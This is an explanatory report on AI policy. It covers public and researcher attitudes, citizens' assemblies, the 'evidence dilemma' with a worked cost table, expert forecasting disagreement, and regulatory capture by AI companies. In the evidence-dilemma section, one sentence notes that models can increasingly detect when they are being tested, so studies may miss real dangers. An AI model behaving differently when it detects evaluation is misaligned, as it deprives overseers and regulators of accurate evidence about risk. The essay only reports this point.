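President Trump dismissed concerns about AI as a hoax and praised the companies' "tremendous self-regulation", according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s untenable strategy for AI*. After signing the White House accord with six of them, he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of federal officials in October. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reported that the force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, said it was considering independent audits but argued that slowing down would not stop other countries from advancing. His objection applies to the US slowing down by itself,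 whereas the employees had asked for an international effort. The closest thing to that is the US–China dialogue on AI, but Trump and Xi had agreed to it in May, before the letter.

Many Americans want more than the signatories of the employees' letter requested. Hindustan Times reported that nearly eight in ten want the development of powerful AI slowed or stopped. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, cited another poll in which 63% believed that AI could destroy humanity. The columnist concluded that companies should instead spend at least 75% of their computing power on serving users, a policy that neither the poll nor the letter had proposed.

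### What AI researchers think of the public's role

The people who sign open letters are a small part of the field. A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed a much larger part of it in the summer of 2024 and published the first results in March 2025. The team found 165,226 authors of recent AI papers on a preprint site and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

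The survey's reported response rate of 7.6% counts all 7,595 people who started it. Only 5,318 finished it, a rate of 5.3%, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of these came from people in universities and research organisations. The survey was available only in English, and researchers who care about AI's place in society were probably more likely to answer.

The team compared the answers with British public surveys from 2023.

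| View | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits of AI outweigh or equal the risks | 87% | 57% |
| The risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI will not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |
| Companies should need the creator's explicit permission to train AI on text or images | 47% in universities, 43% in industry | 37% |

The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, although those based in Britain gave similar answers to the rest. The researchers and the public agreed more about harms than about benefits. Both chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime as the top three harms. On average, the researchers cared less than the public about whether an AI system could explain its decisions.

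In the survey, 3.4% of researchers named existential risk as the thing that worried them most. Karanam, a member of the team, wrote "Our survey suggests not" in answer to the title of her article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* But a researcher could fear extinction and still worry more about something else. The survey also took place before companies released reasoning models, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out, and two years before the attack on Hugging Face.

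*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the team's original report from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, found that researchers tended towards a "deficit model" of the public, the belief that people distrust AI because they do not understand it. Researchers also wanted the public involved "downstream", in how society uses finished systems, more than "upstream", in deciding what to build. When asked about their greatest worry, 5.4% named poor public understanding of AI, and only 0.1%, a handful of people, named the lack of public involvement in governing it. A majority thought that the technology industry had too much say over research priorities, but few thought of the public as a counterweight.

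Members of the public often want an earlier role. CaSE (2026), a British charity that campaigns for science, reported that in a survey of 8,000 UK adults, 41% were interested in using their own experience to help choose research topics and design studies, and 26% in contributing to decisions about funding or policy. These figures are about research in general, and some people who express interest may not give up their free time to take part.

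Research on public attitudes also weakens the deficit model. Roshni Modhvadia, who studies those attitudes, told Communications of the ACM that people have nuanced views of what AI might mean for society, and that these views "do not rely on" technical knowledge. For example, a job applicant can object when software rejects her without giving a reason, even if she does not know how a neural network learns.

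The survey team had its own views on this question. One member, Stilgoe, had already argued for giving the public more say in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, citing the Asilomar conference as an example of scientists setting the agenda for their own regulation. "Deficit model" is a critic's term, and some of the researchers it describes might say they only wanted people to know the facts before they decided.

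### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly gives people time to learn the facts before they decide. Suppose a minister wants residents' advice on whether companies should have to test AI models before release. The organisers send invitations to several thousand randomly chosen addresses, and usually only a few per cent of recipients volunteer. A computer draws, say, 50 names from the volunteers so that the group matches the population in age, sex, ethnicity, education and region. Organisers sometimes match people's existing attitudes to AI as well, because people who are enthusiastic or worried about AI are the most likely to volunteer. They pay the participants so that people on low incomes can take part.

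Before the first meeting, staff write a briefing that explains how AI models work and sets out the arguments about testing. An advisory group, ideally of people who disagree with one another, checks the briefing for bias and helps choose the speakers, who might include an engineer from a developer, a university researcher and a critic of regulation. The residents question the speakers and can often ask to hear from someone else.

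The residents then talk in small groups. A trained facilitator at each table gives no opinions of their own and makes sure that nobody dominates. After several days, the groups draft recommendations and the whole assembly votes on them. The residents present their report, and the minister replies in writing, explaining which recommendations she will act on and why she rejects the rest. She usually has no legal duty to reply, so organisers try to get her to promise a reply before the assembly begins.

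Organisers also use smaller and larger versions. A citizens' jury has about 12 to 24 members. A deliberative poll, a method developed by the American political scientist James Fishkin, can involve more than a thousand people. Participants answer a questionnaire, read a briefing, discuss it in groups, question experts and then answer the questionnaire again. The result is the change in their answers, not joint recommendations. Researchers compare this change with the answers of a similar group that did not deliberate.

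A full assembly is expensive. Britain's climate assembly of 2020 brought together 108 people for six weekends and cost about £520,000.

### Five public deliberations on AI

| Case | Who took part | Who ran it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juries on explaining AI decisions, England, 2019 | 36 people in two juries, for five days each | Health researchers in Manchester and the UK's data protection regulator | The regulator drew on the results in its guidance |
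| People's Panel on AI, UK, 2023 | 11 people | Connected by Data, a campaign group | A chapter in a report on events around the Bletchley summit |
| Deliberative poll on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Stanford University with Meta | Advice to Meta, not to a government |
| Citizens' panel on AI, Belgium, 2024 | 60 people, for three weekends | The Belgian government | A report to ministers; effect unclear |
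| People's AI Stewardship Summits, UK, ending in 2025 | Residents and specialists in five cities | Royal Academy of Engineering | Published records of the discussions |

The English jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, choosing job applicants, and deciding which offenders to send on a rehabilitation course. For each, they weighed a more accurate system that nobody could explain against a less accurate one whose decisions could be explained. Both juries preferred accuracy in the medical cases, but thought explanations were at least as important as accuracy in hiring and criminal justice. Their views were close to those of the AI researchers in the UCL survey on medicine, but not on hiring. In its 2020 guidance, the regulator told organisations to adapt their explanations to the setting.

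The People's Panel met in the week of the Bletchley summit. An organisation that selects panels by lottery chose its 11 members to reflect the country's diversity, according to the organisers' account for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation. They followed the summit from outside and attended the AI Fringe, a series of public events in London. The panel called for a global body to govern AI with citizens taking part, a campaign to raise public awareness, and training for workers. The AI Fringe organisers' report included a chapter from the panel. Connected by Data (2024) wrote the following March that the panel was "still having a ripple effect" on discussions about policy. This is the organisers' own assessment, and a change in policy would be stronger evidence of influence. The government had not commissioned the panel and was not obliged to respond to it.

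Belgium's panel of residents had government support but met at a bad time. Its members wanted people to remain responsible for important decisions and asked for more public education about AI. The European Parliament had already voted for the AI Act by the time they finished in April 2024. Belgium held an election that June, so the ministers who received the report were soon running a caretaker government.

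Meta polled people on how chatbots should give advice and how human they should seem, and had a commercial interest in both answers. After deliberating, most participants accepted chatbots that behave like people or remember past conversations, as long as users know about it.

The Royal Academy of Engineering held its last summit on AI in London in July 2025, after events in Belfast, Glasgow, Liverpool and Swansea. Its *People's AI Stewardship Summit* (2025) describes members of the public taking part alongside entrepreneurs, policy-makers, academics and campaign groups. In a citizens' assembly, by contrast, experts give evidence and the residents then decide among themselves. The London format lets officials hear people's concerns directly, but makes it harder to tell which conclusions came from the public.

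### Can organisers steer the result?

Whoever chooses the speakers can influence what residents conclude, and organisers often have views of their own. According to the University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions*, researchers who reviewed public opinion studies found that people who are positive about AI tend to find a positive public, while critics find a worried one. Their review covered many kinds of research, so it does not show how often this happens in assemblies. Even so, an official should check who paid for a panel and who chose its question.

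Defenders reply that advisory groups whose members have opposing views prevent one-sided evidence, but this depends on who joins. The People's Panel's advisory group included the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and Milltown Partners, the firm that ran the AI Fringe. Their interests differed, but Milltown was helping to oversee a panel that would judge events Milltown itself ran.

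Organisers can also give residents control over the agenda. *Making good* (O'Keeffe, Kambo and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton in which community researchers helped to design the study and analyse the results. This reduces the professionals' influence, although somebody still has to choose the community researchers.

The two English juries agreed, which suggests that the outcome did not depend on which residents took part. But both followed the same programme, so their agreement is weak evidence on whether the programme steered them. Comparing a deliberative poll with a group that did not deliberate has a similar limit, because it shows that the process changed people's minds but not whether the briefing was fair. A better test would give two similar panels the same question and let people with one view choose the speakers for one panel, and people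 with the opposite view choose them for the other.

### Are the groups too small?

Eleven people cannot represent Britain statistically. If half the country supported a proposal, the share of supporters in a random group of 11 would typically be within about 30 percentage points of that figure. For 60 people the margin is 13 points, and for about 390, roughly the number per country in Meta's poll, it is 5. A random panel of 11 also has a 57% chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 5% of the population. Organisers use quotas to prevent this, but one person then has to represent the whole minority.

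Supporters answer that an assembly is valuable for the reasons people give once they have heard the evidence, not as a measure of opinion. A survey can then check how widely others share their view. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023) reported clear and consistent attitudes across studies that used a range of methods, which supports combining methods. This reply works when an assembly gives advice, but it is weaker when a politician claims that "the public" has approved a policy because 60 people voted for it.

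### Do governments act on the recommendations?

Some governments have followed assemblies more closely than others. In 2017 an Irish citizens' assembly recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and voters ended it in a referendum the next year. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but he rejected three immediately and weakened others.

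The results on AI are more modest. The English juries influenced the regulator's guidance because the regulator was already writing it and had helped to organise the juries. Camden, a London borough, asked about 20 residents to help draw up a charter for its use of data. A year later it brought residents back to assess how well the charter was working, according to Icarus' *Citizen’s Jury evaluation*. Bringing people back costs little compared with a new assembly, and it makes it harder for an organiser to hide that it has forgotten a promise.

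In both cases, officials asked for advice before making a decision. They may also have chosen questions on which they were willing to listen. None of the five deliberations in the table is known to have led to a legal limit on what a frontier developer may build. Politicians can reasonably reject a panel's advice, because they were elected and the panel's members were picked by lottery. But if they have promised to explain their reasons in public, residents can at least see whether anyone considered their advice.

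## How can scientists advise when they disagree and the evidence comes late?

Residents in a citizens' assembly hear experts contradict one another and still have to make recommendations. Ministers are in the same position, and on AI the evidence also reaches them late, because models change faster than researchers can study their effects.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the evidence dilemma. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, they warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm. In the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United Nations panel puts more emphasis on delay, writing that policy-makers need evidence to decide well but may get it too late to act. The panel considers the dilemma "serious but not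 insurmountable" and suggests ways to get evidence sooner, such as monitoring models after release.

An example shows what waiting can gain and lose. Suppose a minister is considering compulsory tests for a new kind of AI model, and her advisers see a 40% chance that such models are dangerous. If they are and she does nothing, they will cause £100 million of harm, part of it in the first year. The tests would prevent all of this harm but cost companies £10 million in the first year and £20 million in later years. In a year, a study will show whether the models are dangerous.

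The table gives the expected cost of each choice in millions of pounds, which is the cost of each outcome multiplied by its probability.

| Choice | First-year harm of 20 | First-year harm of 40 | First-year harm of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never require tests | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Require tests now, with no chance of repeal | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Require tests now, repeal if the study finds no danger | 18 | 18 | 18 |
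| Wait for the study | 16 | 24 | 36 |

Compared with a rule she can repeal, waiting saves the first year's £10 million testing cost but leaves a 40% chance of that year's harm. Waiting is therefore better only if that harm would be below £25 million. If she could never repeal the rule, waiting would be better for harm up to £55 million. This difference is the cost of the entrenchment that Bengio's team warns about, and a firm review date would reduce it.

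The study might also be wrong, particularly since models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. If it missed a real danger one time in four, the cost of waiting in the first column would rise from £16 million to £22 million. The repealable rule's cost would rise from £18 million to £24 million, because the minister might repeal it by mistake.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that "the cost of waiting is rising", according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. In the example, a rising cost of waiting would mean moving from the left of the table to the right. But the minister would still need an estimate of the harm and its likelihood.

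### How far do experts differ?

Experts' answers depend partly on how a question defines its terms. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2047. For machines that could fully automate every occupation, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116, though the two questions describe nearly the same thing. Only about 15% of those invited replied, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so the survey is a better guide to the effect of wording than to current opinion.

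Bengio and colleagues report a smaller, more recent pilot study in which participants estimated how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI were to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about whether AI will reach that level.

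The minister does not always need such experts to agree. With first-year harm of £70 million, she should adopt the repealable rule if the chance of danger is above about 14%. If the danger were as likely as the acceleration in the pilot study, she would adopt the rule on the experts' estimate of 20% but wait on the superforecasters' estimate of 8%. With first-year harm of £20 million, she should adopt the rule only if the chance is above 50%, so she would wait on either group's estimate.

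Forecasts for the economy differ more widely. The Panel cites estimates that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years, others that it will raise output by 5% to 7%, and a scenario of full automation in which output grows tenfold while wages collapse. It also cites a large forecasting exercise whose median forecast for the United States is 1.2% a year by 2030. The main text of the United Nations report gives this figure as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but a footnote gives it as productivity growth from all causes, so an official could easily draw the wrong conclusion from it.

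Most of the disagreement in that exercise remained when the experts assumed the same pace of AI progress. They differed mainly over how labour markets would adjust to AI, so better tests of AI models would not bring their views much closer together.

Some apparent disagreements come from comparing different groups of people. The Panel reports that the employment of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15% in relative terms, while effects in Denmark were near zero, and concludes that institutions explain the difference. But Bengio's team says the Danish finding is about overall employment, and reports that overall employment in the United States was not affected either. The difference may therefore have more to do with age than with institutions.

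### Company researchers and university researchers

Where experts work may also affect their forecasts. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could take over AI research, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, and five were at other companies or non-profits.

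Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about how close it was. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to it through steady improvements to existing methods. University researchers more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with an idea that changes a whole field, but one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

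Company researchers said they had watched models improve and seen earlier objections fail. Sceptics replied that companies need to impress investors, and some company researchers acknowledged that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join companies. University researchers described a culture that rewards criticism after decades of broken promises about AI. One added that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers may know more, but each group also has reasons to favour its own view. Interviews cannot show which explanation matters most.

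Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and they found ten of the 25 who took part through personal contacts, including a training programme in AI safety. The share who were worried is therefore not an estimate for the whole field. Their account is also inconsistent in places. In the summary, 17 of the 25 expect companies to increasingly keep their most capable research systems for internal use, but in the detailed results, only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer do.

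The interviewees disagreed about red lines like those scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024. One explained that a more precise limit is easier to check but has less to do with the actual danger. Another feared that a limit would block useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late. Almost all supported some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research.

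### Facts, values and the burden of proof

More evidence would settle only some of these disagreements. It could show how often a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, but how much useful research to give up to prevent one such case is a question of values. While the facts are unclear, what happens depends on who has the burden of proof. Either companies must show that a model is safe before they release it, or the government must show that it is dangerous before restricting it.

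In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The UN Panel lists the same risk among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. An official who thinks the government must prove danger first could accept the same evidence as the developers and see this uncertainty as a reason not to regulate.

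Scientists can favour one burden of proof through their choice of words. The Straits Times reported that Yoshua Bengio told reporters science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement is factual but gives no probability, and science cannot offer such a guarantee for many technologies that governments allow. The statement supports strict rules only if developers have to prove safety. An adviser could avoid favouring one burden of proof by first estimating the probability of harm and then explaining which choices would follow under each burden.

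### Ways to report disagreement

The UN Panel published a consensus text that its members agree with only broadly. Governments learn what 40 experts from many countries can accept, but not who objected to what. For example, the Panel writes that the field is advancing towards, "ultimately, self-improving systems". Elsewhere it writes that "some forecasters" expect AI to speed up its own development, but it does not say how many or what the others think. Bengio's team is more informative on this subject because it explains that experts disagree and gives the forecasts of 20% and 8%.

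Readers may also overestimate the strength of a consensus. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praised the Panel for reaching "a high degree of scientific consensus" on several core issues, although the Panel's members had claimed only broad agreement.

Advisers can be more precise by stating confidence levels. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Bengio's team writes that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" without giving a number, so one minister might take it to mean 55% and another 95%. More simply, the UN Panel lists seven subjects on which it lacks confidence. However, a single confidence level can hide disagreement. If half of a group thinks the probability is 10% and the other half thinks it is 90%, an agreed figure of 50% describes nobody's view.

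Advisers can keep such a disagreement on record by reporting minority views. On jobs, Bengio and colleagues write that some economists expect new work to replace what is lost, while others expect much lower employment and wages. They trace the disagreement to whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. Officials can therefore see what evidence to watch for. But Bengio and colleagues do not say how many economists hold each view, so readers may mistake a rare opinion for a common one.

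Scenarios help officials prepare without choosing a single forecast. The Safety Report includes four from the OECD for the year 2030:

- Progress stalls, and AI still needs close human support, much as passenger aircraft stopped getting faster after 1960.
- Progress slows, and AI becomes a useful assistant.
- Progress continues, and AI can do many professional tasks that take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates, and AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

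A minister can check whether her testing rule would work in all four scenarios. But Bengio's team calls them all plausible without giving probabilities, so she cannot tell how much to spend on preparing for each. She may also be tempted to plan for the one that suits her.

The main advantage of forecasts with dates and numbers is that they can be proved wrong more clearly than a phrase such as "rapid improvement". In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts saw a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. The Panel reports that the best score had already reached 88% in 2026. The two sets of problems may differ, but the experts appear to have expected too little progress.

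Officials can also use such forecasts to learn whom to trust. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If AI progress does not speed up as in the pilot study, a forecast of 8% scores about 0.006 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.04. If it does, they score about 0.85 and 0.64. Officials need many forecasts from the same people, because one result is little evidence of how well someone forecasts.

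Forecasting works best for questions with clear answers, and those may not be the questions that matter most. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model with 90% accuracy on a programming test may still be unable to build working software. A forecaster could therefore predict the test score correctly and still tell a minister little about the risk.

These methods can be combined. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans its next annual report for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The report could keep its consensus text and add each member's anonymous probability estimates for a few precise questions.

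### Should AI policy wait for evidence?

In the 2025 *Science* article *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that AI policy should be based on evidence and should also help to produce it. His co-authors included the three leaders of California's working group. The article called on governments to encourage tests before release, make companies disclose more about safety, protect outside researchers who study models in good faith, and monitor harm after release.

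One reason to tie rules to evidence is that a particular rule may not reduce a danger, even when the danger is real. The UN Panel counted over 40 types of instruments for governing AI and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured. A government that adds another instrument without checking whether it works may only create paperwork.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn of the opposite mistake in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence but argue that governments that demand too much of it before acting will neglect some risks, especially new or hard-to-measure ones. They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose 15 policy goals for uncovering evidence, including registering models, reporting incidents and having outsiders assess risks.

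Their warning is particularly relevant to AI because, according to the United Nations report, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. If a government must prove danger before it can demand information, developers partly control when regulation can begin.

The two groups agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and Casper both helped write the 2026 Safety Report, and both papers support rules that generate evidence. Suppose the minister adopts a disclosure rule that costs £1 million and lets the study finish in six months. If first-year harm is £40 million, spread evenly over the year, the expected cost of waiting falls from £24 million to £19 million. The expected cost of requiring tests now, with the option of repeal, falls from £18 million to £16 million. Because the disclosure rule lowers the cost of either choice, people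 who disagree about compulsory tests can still support it.

Governments face a harder decision if the evidence is still unclear after companies have disclosed more. A government can repeal a testing rule, although officials and companies that depend on it may resist. Acting on weaker evidence is easier to justify when a mistake would be permanent, such as releasing a dangerous open-weight model, than when officials could correct it within a few months.

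### Could a conference lead scientific consensus?

Bommasani (2025) proposed in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, help scientists work out what they agree on. He thought that many researchers were producing evidence and the Safety Report summarised it well, but there was no established process for forming a consensus. His model is the IPCC, where experts seek agreement through debate instead of voting. If they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty on a fixed scale and can publish alternative interpretations.

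NeurIPS could involve far more people than an appointed panel. More than 16,000 people from universities and companies in many countries attended in person in 2024, and others could take part through its online review system. Bommasani considered the government summits too political for the task and thought the Safety Report's writers already had enough to do.

Bommasani acknowledged that many NeurIPS participants work in the AI industry and that the conference depends heavily on industry money. He thought it could manage these conflicts of interest much as it does when reviewing papers. But the review rules mainly stop researchers from judging the work of close colleagues, and they would be less effective if a large share of the participants worked for companies that the policy would affect.

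Many questions in AI policy need expertise beyond AI research. AI researchers at a conference can judge whether a safeguard is technically feasible, but they know less about how labour markets will adjust to AI or whether a novice could produce a pathogen. The IPCC has separate working groups on the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. NeurIPS would have to recruit economists, biologists and lawyers to cover a similar range of subjects.

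Since Bommasani wrote the paper, the UN has formed its Panel with a mandate to record scientific consensus and disagreement, which narrows the gap he described. He also warned that parallel efforts could fragment a consensus, although governments can trust a conclusion more when independent groups reach it.

NeurIPS may be better suited to measuring disagreement than to resolving it. It could ask participants for probabilities on precise questions, publish the answers by type of employer, and score them once the outcomes are known. Respondents would still be volunteers, but there could be thousands instead of 25. After a few years, the scores would show whether company researchers predict AI progress better than university researchers.

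## When does advice serve the adviser's interests instead of the public's?

Scoring forecasts would show which experts predict AI progress well but not whose interests they serve, because an accurate forecaster can still recommend the rule that suits her employer. AI companies, their critics and people who warn of catastrophe have all been accused of regulatory capture, often by people who do not explain what would prove it.

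### What would prove capture?

Carpenter and Moss's standard requires a defined public interest, a shift of policy away from it, and deliberate action by the interested group that caused much of the shift. Suppose a minister's draft law requires outside experts to test new AI models, but the final law lets companies test their own. An accuser would first have to give a refutable reason why outside testing is better for the public. One such reason is that outside testers find dangers that companies miss, which researchers could check by comparing the two sets of results. Comparing the two versions of the law would show the shift. The accuser would then need letters, meeting notes or witnesses to show that companies knowingly pushed for the weaker version, and that the minister changed the law because of their pressure and not because money for testers had run out.

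A motive to favour an industry is not enough to prove that the industry captured a regulator. Carpenter and Moss mention a member of the US telecommunications regulator who cast pivotal votes in a series of decisions that favoured the industry, and just over a year later took a senior job at a company the agency regulated. Carpenter and Moss consider capture plausible in this case but unproven. Even in their strongest American example, the board that once decided which airlines could enter the market, there is no firm proof that the airlines caused the board's policies. They accept that such a strict standard of proof will miss some real cases.

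Capture can also be weak or strong. Under weak capture, a special interest makes a rule less useful, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the rule or replaced it completely. In the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter reject the older view that powerful firms always get everything they want.

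Early writers on regulatory capture worried mainly that established companies would obtain strict rules to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which companies weaken rules or their enforcement. They also accept that other groups, such as activists who value safety more than the public does, can capture a rule. People have alleged all three kinds of capture in AI policy.

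### How companies influence AI policy in Washington

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, researchers, and people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviews were with experts at European think tanks, one of them British. The team did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

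The interviewer asked the experts what AI rules should achieve and what companies wanted from those rules. He then showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. Two members of the team independently sorted the answers into categories, and the other two settled any disagreements. The table shows the ways of influencing policy that came up most often.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | An example from the interviews |
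|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 | Arguing that regulation would cost the US its race with China |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture: influence over researchers | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management: choosing what to disclose | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
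| Status | 7 | Dismissing experts outside the industry as out of date |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Only one interview dealt with flooding officials with information, which fits Tran and colleagues' finding that businesses cite less in their comments than most other organisations do. The former congressional staffer described a different way to use expertise, saying that companies like to argue about technical details because they know more about these than anyone else, just as the military would win an argument about its own statistics. Even if everything a company says is true, groups with a stake in the policy and no engineers of their own find it hard to take part.

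Most of the experts feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. Most also did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI by then. They disagreed about what the policy was for. Wei and colleagues counted 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. This makes it hard to meet the first part of the standard of proof, because people who disagree about the public interest will also disagree about whether a policy has moved away from it.

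The counts measure how often experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy. The team found its interviewees partly through personal referrals, and the list of channels may have prompted some answers. Company employees might have described the same meetings differently.

### Who pays for AI research?

It is hard to prove that industry has captured academic AI research, but researchers can measure how much the field depends on industry. In *Science* in 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Over a similar period, the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author rose from 22% to 38%. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021.

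The same article compared the $1.5 billion that US government agencies outside defence allocated to AI in 2021 with the more than $340 billion that companies spent worldwide. The gap in research money is smaller than this suggests, because the companies' figure covers much more than research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimated in 2025 that companies also owned about 80% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, up from 40% in 2019.

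University researchers who want to study large models often need a company's help. One expert told Wei and colleagues that this favours research useful to whoever owns the computers. Another pointed out that companies don't need to change anyone's mind, because they can support researchers who already agree with them. A third recalled asking a group of outspoken critics of corporate influence at a conference on fairness in computing how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had.

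Dependence does not prove bias, but in medicine industry sponsorship is associated with more favourable findings. A 2017 Cochrane review of drug and device studies found that those with industry sponsors were 27% more likely than those with other sponsors to report favourable results, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The usual checks on a study's methods did not explain the difference. Comparable evidence on AI is scarce, partly because few independent laboratories can repeat a company's experiment on a frontier model.

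### Do companies use their expertise to weaken rules?

In June 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had privately asked EU officials for a softer AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. In a 2022 paper for officials, the company had argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk. The draft the European Parliament approved in 2023 no longer suggested that general-purpose models were inherently high-risk. Two experts told Wei and colleagues about Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for looser rules in the AI Act.

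The drafts show that the text moved closer to what the companies wanted, but they don't show why. Other companies and some governments wanted similar changes, and the final Act did impose separate duties on general-purpose models.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for corporate influence in news articles published around major international AI events. They identified 27 established patterns of influence, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, which compares the companies' techniques to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. They counted 249 instances. The most common were attempts to shape the narrative about AI, and violations or disputed readings of existing law. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications.

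Birhane and colleagues found that the framing of the debate was important in news articles, as Wei and colleagues had found in interviews. But Birhane and colleagues treat capture as an emergency, whereas Wei and colleagues warn against declaring that it has already happened. A news report that a company called a rule harmful is evidence that the company tried to influence policy. To prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, an accuser would also have to show that the attempt succeeded and left the public worse off.

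The companies' best defence is that without them officials write bad rules, such as China's unworkable first draft on training data. But officials may need facts from a company and not its opinion on what the law should be. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, rejects the further claim that AI is too hard for Congress to understand. She calls this "a convenient narrative" that shifts accountability from elected politicians to the industry.

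### Does talk of catastrophe protect large companies?

In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering", and that the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. The AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun made a similar accusation against leading AI companies in 2023.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how people with moral motives and people with financial ones can support the same rule. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally on Sundays. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI regulation, with people sincerely worried about AI as the Baptists and heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. *Law Proofing the Future* adds that a few large companies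 gain a lot from such rules while each member of the public loses only a little, so the companies have more reason to organise. A required test that costs every developer £10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns £10 billion, but half the revenue of a smaller competitor that earns £20 million.

Goanta, Aletras and colleagues (2023) extended the charge to academics in *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)*. They feared that the most visible people in industry and universities would capture regulation, although a "silent majority" of language technology researchers might not share those people's views. They thought that two camps dominated the debate, one concerned with extinction and the other with ethics and present harms. They did not survey the majority, but the later survey by the UCL team gives them some support, since few AI researchers named existential risk as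 their greatest worry.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks that the company had supported California's SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that wanted to harm start-ups would probably not have backed this exemption for smaller developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed the stricter SB 1047. Some of the best-known people who warn of catastrophe, such as Yoshua Bengio, do not work for a frontier developer. One expert told Wei and colleagues that rules are hardly a barrier to rivals when training a model costs a billion dollars, because few could afford it anyway.

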